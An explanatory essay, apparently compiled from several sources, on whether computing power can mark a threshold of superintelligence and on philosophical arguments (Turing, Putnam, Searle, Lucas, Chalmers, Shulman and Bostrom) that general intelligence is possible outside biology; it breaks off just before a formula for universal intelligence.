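# Whether computing power can mark the threshold of superintelligence, and why general intelligence is thought possible in matter

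## Computing power, competence and the idea of a threshold

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of intellect far more capable than any human being. People who expect machines to become superintelligent have often tried to predict when, and many have based their predictions on computing power, meaning the number of calculations a machine can do in a second or the number used to train it. Computing power is appealing as a measure because engineers can count calculations, whereas there is no agreed way to measure intelligence. The threshold would be the amount of computing power at which machines match or surpass people. The idea usually rests on an older philosophical argument that brains are physical things that think, so other physical things could think too. Since that argument is only about what is possible, one can accept it and still doubt that any count of calculations would tell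 us when a machine had matched or surpassed people.

The question of a threshold has recently become practical. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". Setting such a limit requires something to measure. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, used alongside other tests. European law already uses a different measure, the amount of computation used in training.

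### A definition by performance

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a widely used definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He adds that it might run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and he leaves open whether it would be conscious. The definition concerns what the intellect can do and specifies no number of operations per second, so great computing power is neither required nor sufficient to meet it.

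He also rules out companies and the scientific community. They do things no individual could, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do far worse than one person. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This exclusion is relevant to computing power because the scientific community has, by any count, the processing capacity of millions of brains and still isn't a superintelligence in this sense.

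Human-level AI is a lower threshold than superintelligence, reached when a machine can do about the full range of intellectual work that a capable person can. Both thresholds concern competence, meaning what a system can do, as shown by its performance on tasks, including tasks that are new to it.

Neither mark is precise. "Much smarter" and "practically every field" are matters of judgement, and a system can be far ahead in one field and behind in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than a hundred independent experts, calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because they excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. A figure for computing power, by contrast, is a single, definite number.

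Some critics conclude that superintelligence is a confused idea because it treats intelligence as a single quantity that one can have more or less of. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It*, agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity but rejects their conclusion. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet the gap between humans and chimpanzees is plain to see. This argument seems right, but it supports only the idea of a large gap between machines and people, not a precise point at which the gap opens.

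### What "computing power" counts

"Computing power" can refer to several quantities, and arguments about superintelligence switch between them. The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, however long the training takes.

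*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second at the low precision common in AI training. In a week, or 604,800 seconds, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP, a total that recurs in debates about regulation, would take some 530,000 chip-weeks, or roughly ten thousand chips running for a year. Twenty thousand chips would reach the same total in six months. These figures assume full speed throughout, which real training runs don't manage. So neither the amount of training compute nor the speed of the hardware can be worked out from the other alone.

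A fast computer will still run a large model poorly, or not at all, if it has too little memory to hold the numbers it works on. Bostrom set memory aside in 1998 because computers had had about one byte of memory for every operation per second throughout their history, and because he thought speed would limit brain simulation more than memory would.

Inference compute is the number of operations a trained model performs while it answers a question or carries out a task. It grows with every user and with every extra minute the model spends on a problem, and training compute does not include it.

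The word "compute" is ambiguous, since people use it for the total amount of computation, the speed of computation, the chips, or the combination of chips, software and infrastructure.

### How a model is made and used

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in a network. Training adjusts these numbers, mainly in a stage called pretraining, when developers feed the network an enormous quantity of text and other material. A language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this continues over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, and its average error in predicting the next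 piece of text is its pretraining loss.

A base model can continue a document but is an unreliable assistant. Developers therefore train it further, and reinforcement learning is an important method at this stage. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a computer can check many of the answers. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, and that pretraining loss does not depend on this later learning.

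Models also need computing power after training, each time they run. Many current models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they give an answer, and longer chains use more of this inference compute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the extra computation can solve problems that larger base models cannot.

Researchers disagree about how much of the final competence comes from each stage. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives pretraining the main role. In his account, developers build a large computer, use it to pretrain a predictor, and then use prompting, further training or reinforcement learning to draw out abilities already latent in the predictor. He also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases capability without improving the model's predictions.

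Two models pretrained with the same amount of compute can differ widely in what they can do because of later improvements. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and they recommended leaving it out of the count. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining could help as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to later training and to compute used when the model is run.

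### Why speed is not competence

A much simpler case, finding one name in an alphabetical list of a billion, shows how method and speed trade off. Checking the entries in order from the top takes about 500 million comparisons on average, because the name may be anywhere. A better method is to compare the name with the middle entry, use the alphabetical order to discard the half that can't contain it, and repeat with the half that remains. Thirty halvings are enough, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

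If the plodding method runs on a machine that makes a billion comparisons a second, and repeated halving runs on one that makes a thousand, the first machine takes half a second on average and the second takes three hundredths of a second. The second machine is a million times slower but finishes in about a seventeenth of the time, and it would still finish first until the difference in speed reached roughly 17 million to one. Ranking the two by operations per second would therefore wrongly put the first machine ahead.

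Halving works only on a sorted list, and sorting a billion names takes something like 30 billion comparisons. That is far more than a single search of the unsorted list would take, but after about sixty searches, sorting has saved as many comparisons as it required. Training and inference are related in much the same way. Training uses a large amount of computing once, and the trained model then needs comparatively little to answer each question. How much computing an answer took therefore depends on whether training is counted.

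The example shows a better method saving time but not adding a new ability, since both machines eventually find the name. This distinction matters less with harder problems, because a machine cannot in practice complete a search that would outlast the solar system. Speed also helps, since doubling the speed of either machine halves the time it needs. Researchers call the other factor algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Any argument from computing power to competence depends on an assumption about it.

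### Four things a threshold might mean

The claim that computing power marks the threshold of superintelligence could mean any of four things, and the evidence supports them to very different degrees.

The claim might be that a certain amount of computing power is *necessary*. In a loose sense this must be true, since a machine that performs no operations does nothing. Bostrom used the idea to explain why AI research had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s. The machines available to researchers ran at about a million operations a second, which he thought comparable to an insect, so no programming, however clever, could have brought them to human level. But it is hard to say where the minimum lies. For the sorted list, mathematicians can prove that no method that works by comparing names can guarantee success in fewer than thirty comparisons. Nobody has a proof of that kind for general intelligence.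 The human brain shows how much computing power is enough for one design, but a better design might need less.

Computing power alone, however great, would not make a machine superintelligent. Bostrom, who was optimistic about hardware, said that superintelligence needs software as well. He noted that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than people do but lack human-level language and abstract understanding. He suspected that some fairly simple difference in the brain accounts for this. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a mind, but the difference would still be one of organisation rather than size. If a machine already had human-level abilities, faster chips would produce what Bostrom calls "weak superintelligence", an intellect with about the abilities of a human brain that runs much faster.

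More modestly, computing power might be a *statistical predictor*, meaning that models with more of it tend to be more capable. The evidence for this is good among models trained by the same method. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) covered ten model sizes and eleven pretraining budgets, from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At every size, models with more pretraining did better on benchmarks, and those with stronger pretraining kept their lead after fine-tuning on puzzles. The models were small, and even the largest budget was less than a millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

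Comparisons between developers and between years are less reliable because the methods change. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the company's Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the state of the art. A ranking by training compute would have placed those models behind the largest ones of 2025. McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders suppose, though he still called it an important foundation for AI research, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026).

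Finally, a threshold might only trigger closer inspection. Regulators who use one this way want an early, easily obtained sign of which models to examine, and need not believe that anything special happens at the line. Training compute suits them because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify it. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter" and call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also uses a compute threshold to select models for scrutiny, with separate capability and risk thresholds for other purposes. A filter can be wrong about many individual models and still be useful, provided that the inspection is competent and few dangerous models fall below the threshold. McCandlish's figures are relevant to the second condition because they show capable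 models below a line that many people had thought high enough to separate the frontier from the rest.

### From possible minds to a number

An argument from the brain to a computing threshold has several steps, and each needs its own support. The first is the claim that general intelligence can exist in matter other than brains. That claim does not establish how much computing general intelligence requires, so the next step is to estimate it. Bostrom put it at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, depending on how closely a machine would have to imitate the brain. To predict a date from such an estimate, a forecaster also needs a trend in the speed or price of computers and an assumption that suitable software will arrive in time.

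Turning an estimate of the brain's computing power into a training threshold also requires a change of unit. Brain estimates are rates, in FLOP/s, while the thresholds now in use are totals, in FLOP. Converting one to the other requires deciding how long the machine has to learn and how efficiently it learns. The result still has to be checked against performance, because superintelligence is defined by performance. That means testing the system itself on problems that are new to it, and deciding how large a lead over the best human minds counts as "much smarter".

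## From brains to other matter: the argument that a machine can be intelligent

The case for intelligent machines starts from the one kind of object that everyone agrees is intelligent. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, consists of common chemical elements and, as far as anyone can tell, obeys the same physical laws as a kettle. If matter in that arrangement can think, perhaps matter in some other arrangement can too. In steps, the argument is:

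1. The human brain is a physical system, and human intelligence comes from its workings.
2. Whether a system is intelligent depends on what it does, whatever its material.
3. Some physical system that is not alive can do what the brain does.
4. Therefore general intelligence is possible outside biology.

Intelligence here again means competence. Many of the best-known objections concern other questions, such as whether a machine would understand its work or feel anything while doing it. A machine that did neither could still match people at every kind of intellectual work.

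The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more ambitious version, the emulation argument, in *The Singularity* (2010). Its premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that if they emulate it, there will be AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. His conclusion is a prediction, so he has to make assumptions about future engineering that the four steps above leave out.

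### The brain as a physical system

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, and he points out that every organ of the body seems to be one. Medical evidence gives good reason to include the brain. A stroke in a particular part of the brain can take away speech while leaving other abilities largely intact, and a measured dose of anaesthetic can stop a person thinking.

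Dualists, who hold that some aspects of the mind are not physical, can accept this argument. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness. But to block the argument, a dualist has to believe that something non-physical alters what neurons do, enough to change what people say and write, and that no engineer could reproduce its effects. Chalmers sees little evidence for such a strong view but doesn't call the matter settled. His caution seems fair, since nobody has yet traced every physical step between hearing a question and answering it aloud.

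Even a religious dualist can accept that a machine could be intelligent. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered the objection that God gives immortal souls only to people. He replied that this puts an odd limit on God's omnipotence, since a God who could give a soul to an elephant with a good enough brain could also give one to a machine.

### What the brain does and what it is made of

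Intelligence might still belong only to living tissue. Turing thought people made too much of brains and computers both using electricity. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer, the Analytical Engine, that used only wheels and cards. It would have been about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer of Turing's day, but with enough storage and time it could have done the same calculations. Turing concluded that anyone looking for similarities between brains and computers should look for mathematical ones.

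The same paper gives the example of a wheel that turns through a third of a circle every second, so it has three resting positions. A lever can hold the wheel still, and a lamp lights in one of the positions. A short table describes the device completely by listing the next position for each combination of position and lever setting, and whether the lamp is on in each position. The table doesn't include what the wheel is made of. Three children passing a hat round a circle once a second, and pausing whenever an adult raised a hand, would fit the same table if one of them switched on a torch whenever she held the hat.

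In 1967 Hilary Putnam applied this idea to minds in *The Nature of Mental States*, using pain as his example. He proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, whereas his opponents held that it is a physical and chemical state of the brain. A functional state is defined by its place in a table like the one for the wheel, though vastly larger. For every combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each next state and each movement. Putnam offered this as an empirical hypothesis, more plausible than his opponents' view. He noted that it is compatible even with dualism, since a body together with a soul could fit such a table.

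Putnam's main evidence was the octopus. Anyone who identifies pain with a brain state must find one physical and chemical state that occurs in mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain, and that could not occur in any creature that doesn't. Putnam admitted that this was possible. Octopus and mammal eyes are nearly identical in structure although they evolved from different kinds of cells, and the physical basis of pain might have evolved in a similar way. But his opponents' theory covered every psychological state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in different species. The claim that many distinct physical kinds can realise the same psychological kind became known as multiple realisability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* credits Putnam with bringing it into the philosophy of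 mind.

Critics have since questioned how common multiple realization is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early opponents asked whether the supposed cases had nothing physical in common. If all examples of memory are alike, perhaps they share a neural property that nobody has noticed. Polger and Shapiro go further in *The Multiple Realization Book*, arguing that in a genuine case two things must do the same job but differ in kind in the very features that enable them to do it. Two corkscrews whose handles differ only in colour don't qualify, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. A slight difference in handle length isn't enough either, because although length matters to the job, it varies among corkscrews of a single kind. Many of the favourite examples fail this test, and Polger and Shapiro conclude that the evidence for multiple realization is much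 weaker than philosophers suppose. They also deny that artificial intelligence supplies the missing evidence.

They may well be right about minds, but the premise needed here is weaker than Putnam's. He held that octopuses and people can share the same psychological state. Competence requires only that two systems can do the same work, as when a calculator and an accountant add up the same column without sharing any psychological state. Machines that write software and solve research problems in mathematics show that a good deal of intellectual work does not need neurons. They are direct evidence that machines can have part of the range of human ability, and the argument from the brain is a reason to expect that the rest is possible too.

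Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, accepts that function matters but doubts that signals passing between neurons are an adequate description of it. Brains also have electrical rhythms that spread across large regions, and their cells constantly rebuild themselves through chemical reactions in water. In "Mind, Matter, and Metabolism" (2016), he argues that features like these may be part of what makes a mind. If so, a chip that copied only the pattern of firing would leave out some of what the brain does.

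His main interest is in subjective experience, where the point may be decisive. For competence, one can reply that an emulation could include the rhythms and the chemistry if they turned out to matter. The objection therefore doesn't rule out a competent machine, though including these details would take more computing. Nobody knows how much detail a copy would need, and the answer could change the amount of computing by many orders of magnitude.

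### Understanding, consciousness and performance

The most famous argument against thinking machines is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes other shapes out, and the rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the conversation. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

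Some opponents answer that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even if the man does not, just as nobody expects a single neuron to understand English. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still know no Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years, but the answer does not affect whether a machine can be competent, because Searle's thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker would. He also believed that brains are machines, and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

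He also remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. The comparison may hold for feelings, but it is a poor one for intellectual work, because a good enough simulation of a process that produces information also produces that information. A simulated calculation gives the actual sum, and a simulated chess player can beat a real one.

Turing had responded to an earlier version of this argument. In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery, said that he would not accept a machine as the equal of a brain until it could write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice people politely assume that everyone thinks, and he suspected that Jefferson would assume the same of a machine that could defend its choice of words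 under questioning. Turing did not deny that consciousness was mysterious, but he doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before asking what machines could do.

Ned Block's 1981 objection is more awkward because it concerns the definition of intelligence by behaviour. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and looks up its next line. It would pass for a person, but it seems to have no intelligence. Chalmers deals with both Block and Searle by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave. His reason is that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside them.

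The stipulation is easier to accept given how many conversations Block's machine would have to store. An alphabet of thirty characters yields about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ strings a thousand characters long. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them made sense, the machine would still have to store some 10⁴⁷⁷ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any machine that fits in the universe and handles questions nobody foresaw must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking up answers.

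The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, a name Searle also used for his own position. Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive. A brain belongs to a body that has to keep itself going, and he traces feelings to the brain's role in regulating that body. He also doubts that software and hardware can be separated in a brain as they can in a computer. But he distinguishes sharply between intelligence and consciousness, which he thinks occur together in people but need not do so elsewhere, and he accepts that AI could become far more capable without becoming conscious. His view is therefore compatible with the claim that a machine can be intelligent.

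### How one physical system can copy another

If function is what counts, someone still has to show that another system could perform the brain's functions. Turing began with discrete-state machines, which click from one definite state to another. A table can describe any such machine, so a digital computer can store the table and work out what the machine would do next. For this reason he called digital computers universal. One computer can mimic any discrete-state machine if it has enough storage, works fast enough and has the right program. These conditions matter a great deal when the subject is computing power, and Turing explicitly left "considerations of speed apart".

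Turing admitted that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine, because nerve impulses vary continuously and a small error in the size of one may greatly alter the next. He answered this objection with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine of his time that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for the value of π. But it could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, choosing 3.14 slightly more than half the time, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

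The physicist David Deutsch (1985) gave the argument a more general basis in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing had each conjectured, in effect, that one simple type of computer, the Turing machine, can compute everything that people would naturally regard as computable. Deutsch thought this vague and replaced it with the physical principle that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finitely realisable physical system. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original, even statistically. A computer works by finite means if each step changes only a finite part of it, depends only on a finite part, and follows a finite rule.

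Classical physics violates the principle. The states of a classical system form a continuum, while all possible programs can be listed one after another, so there are fewer programs than states. Quantum theory comes closer to satisfying the principle. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a system with finitely many distinguishable states.

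He left open whether all real objects are like this, but the physics of black holes suggests that they are. On that theory, a region with surface area A has at most exp(Ac³/4ħG) distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and G the gravitational constant. For a sphere ten centimetres in radius, large enough to hold a brain, the exponent is about 10⁶⁸. The number of states is finite, as the principle requires, but too large to help us estimate how much computing human abilities take.

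A quantum computer computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, and an ordinary computer can simulate it, though perhaps very slowly. The principle cannot be proved by logic alone. Deutsch compares it to the conservation of energy, which no single observation could contradict but which physicists would abandon if a well-tested theory conflicted with it. Both logic and the bare postulates of quantum theory allow physical processes that compute what no Turing machine can, but nobody has found such a process in the brain or anywhere else.

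### Gödel's theorem and the proofs of 2026

Some critics think that mathematicians' minds are the exception. *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) bases this case on a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. The theorem concerns a formal system S, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. S must include simple arithmetic and be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G, in the language of S, that amounts to "S does not prove G".

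If S proved G, S could also prove that this proof exists, and that would be a proof that G is false. S would then be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it does not prove G. Since G is the statement that S does not prove G, G is then true.

Lucas argued that a machine has a definite number of initial assumptions and types of operation. One can write these down as axioms and rules, so the arithmetical truths that the machine can produce are the theorems of a formal system. The machine therefore cannot produce its own Gödel sentence, G, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Adding G to the axioms only creates a new machine with a new unprovable sentence.

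Turing had already answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He wrote that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits, and that people give wrong answers too often to take much pride in catching out a machine. He added that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them, and another machine may be cleverer. Lucas replied that he was trying to show that minds are different from machines, not that they are superior. He said he needed to defeat only the particular machine proposed as a model of his mind, and could do so whichever machine someone chose.

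The weak point in Lucas's argument is consistency. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* S is consistent then G is true, and a suitable machine can prove that conditional as well as any person can. To assert G outright, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent. If the machine is supposed to be a model of Lucas, he has to know that he is consistent himself, but by Gödel's second theorem no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* records that a critic raised this objection with Lucas in conversation before he published.

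Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would prove anything. But people who correct the errors they notice still can't be sure that none remain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by C. H. Whiteley, who asked what Lucas would make of the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, and if he can't consistently assert it, it is true, so he seems to have a limitation much like the machine's.

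The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and 1994 and drew a larger conclusion. He holds that mathematical understanding depends on quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce and that present physics does not fully describe. As Chalmers observes, this would not make artificial intelligence impossible even if it were true. It would show at most that ordinary computers are unsuitable. The brain in Penrose's account is still a mechanism, and engineers could try to build the same processes into something else.

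In November 2026 ordinary computers produced evidence that a machine can be intelligent. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP the same month. This problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Mathematicians have long known quick ways to compute the determinant. The new proofs establish that no method using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications will compute the permanent. Both of these proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

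These results discredit a looser belief that often accompanies Lucas's argument, that Gödel's theorem explains why machines lack the insight to do hard mathematics. They do not refute the argument itself, because no consistent machine of the kind Lucas described can prove its own G. A proof that Lean accepts is a derivation in a formal system, which Lucas said machines could produce, and he expected them to outdo people in many respects.

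Penrose's position is harder to defend. In principle, a machine could prove any provable theorem without insight by checking every possible proof in order of length. For a long proof, that search would take longer than the stars will last, so these systems must narrow it somehow. If narrowing it required a process that no algorithm can reproduce, computer chips could not have done it. A defender might say that the models' insight came from the human mathematics in their training data, or from the people who guided them. Perhaps much of it did, but applying it to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades still took work, and the machines did a large part of that work by computation.

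### Complex systems and the split between software and hardware

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use applied mathematics to reach a conclusion like Lucas's. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they describe a human being as a complex system whose parts and behaviour keep changing with its history and surroundings. They argue that no one can write equations that predict such a system for long, and that computers can run only what someone can model mathematically. They conclude that no computer will have human-level intelligence.

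They are right that predicting what a particular brain will do is hopeless, but reproducing its abilities does not require this. Turing himself remarked that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre could determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. A cup of coffee may alter what someone thinks and says for the rest of the day without making them less intelligent. An emulation that drifted away from its original in the same way would be no less competent.

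No one needs a mathematical theory of intelligence to build an intelligent machine. The networks behind current AI systems acquired their abilities in training, and their developers cannot write down what the networks learned. Turing wanted his definition of a machine to cover such cases, where engineers build a working machine by largely experimental methods but cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates.

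Landgrebe and Smith respond that a trained network captures only the regularities in its data, while human life, especially conversation, keeps departing from them. This claim was testable, and the evidence now counts against it, since AI systems converse at length on unforeseen subjects and solve problems whose answers were not in anyone's data. AI may still prove unable to match some human abilities for the reasons they give, but they meant their argument to apply to conversation too.

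Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, objects instead to treating intelligence as a property of software. He argues that what a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so claims about how a hypothetical software superintelligence would behave have no firm basis. He calls this mistake computational dualism because it replaces the older split between mind and body with one between software and hardware. He would rather treat a thinking system as part of its environment, and defines intelligence as the ability to generalise, identify causes and adapt.

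Bennett's objection to judging programs in isolation is a good one. A program that drives a car well on a fast chip may crash it on a slow one, although both chips can carry out the same instructions. But the claim that general intelligence is possible outside biology is about whole physical systems, including their hardware, and Bennett's approach allows for those.

### What the evolution of intelligence can tell us

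Chalmers sets out another argument, based on evolution. Its first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and its second is that if evolution did this, people can produce AI before long. Evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some, should in principle be much faster. Chalmers suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who rejects the first must say what else was involved.

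It is hard to fault this as an argument that intelligence is possible, because whatever has happened can happen. It is much weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, and *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines why in detail. Imagine one universe in which evolution produces human-level intelligence on most planets with life, and another in which this takes so much luck that it happens on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both universes, everyone able to ask how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did evolve, so they can't tell from their own origins which universe they are in. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

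How much the effect weakens the argument depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules for such reasoning using a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. One of them, who knows all this, learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms.

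Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the people who exist. After heads everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only one person in a hundred is, so she should now give heads a probability of 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. She should then start out thinking tails is a hundred times more likely than heads, and return to even odds when she learns her room number.

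Under the self-indication assumption, we should think the universe in which intelligence is common 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely than we otherwise would, because it contains 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence favoured the universe of rare luck by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts the assumption should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve. They concede that it may seem objectionable to draw such strong conclusions from almost no observation of the world. Anyone who shares that concern has to examine the evolutionary record.

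The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not on other branches of the family tree. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose branch separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are also clever. One crow, named Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook without prior training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

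These cases suggest that getting from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals did not take extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom caution, however, that all these animals inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, that the octopus's kind of cleverness might not scale up, and that no branch other than ours has reached the human level.

The timing of evolution also gives a clue to how many improbable steps intelligence required. Suppose there were n successive steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the Earth's habitable lifetime. The chance of completing all of them within a time t is then roughly proportional to tⁿ. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the economist Robin Hanson assumed that it would stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets where every step succeeds in time, the share that finish as early as ours did is therefore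 about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. This is about a fifth for seven steps (Hanson gives 21 per cent) and about three in ten billion for a hundred.

The evolution of intelligence probably required only a few highly improbable steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The model cannot show how improbable each step was, because on planets where intelligence evolves in time, very hard steps and far harder ones take about equally long. They think the evolutionary argument still holds in a weakened form, and that the evolutionary record supports it moderately under the self-sampling assumption and strongly under the self-indication assumption.

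### Possibility without a quantity or a date

None of the objections shows that general intelligence must be biological. It is reasonable to accept that a machine could do the full range of human intellectual work, because this conclusion rests on well-supported claims about brains and physics. Evidence could still overturn it, most obviously by revealing a process in the brain that no machine could reproduce.

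Chalmers points out that beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation of a brain is no more intelligent, just as biological reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to improve on it. Reaching superintelligence would take a method that people can extend, such as machine learning. He thinks humans are unlikely to be at the upper limit of intelligence, but he presents this as a judgement of plausibility, and the argument from the brain does not establish it.

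The argument does not establish how much computing an intelligent machine would need, either. Turing set speed aside when he explained universality, and Deutsch's principle guarantees that a simulation is possible but sets no limit on how long it would take. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that rerunning the evolution of nervous systems on computers within a year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. They added that a more efficient search might reduce this by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, though no one knew how much. The argument also leaves open whether people could find a suitable design with any feasible amount of computing, and some computer scientists argue that the general problem is intractable.

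The only timeframe in Chalmers's argument is "before long", a phrase in his premises that he took to mean "within centuries". He distrusted forecasts based on growth in computing power because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

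## Whether a general learner can be built

A machine can be highly skilled and still be unable to learn new skills. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But as Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*, Kasparov would still have been a strong player if someone had changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reworked it. People regularly master jobs that did not exist when they were born, so a machine that matches them must be able to learn.

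Brains already learn in this general way, but engineers would need a method that runs on a computer they could build.

### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good learner notices and changes its guess. Almost any game, exam or job can be described this way.

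They then combine an agent's results in all possible environments into one score:

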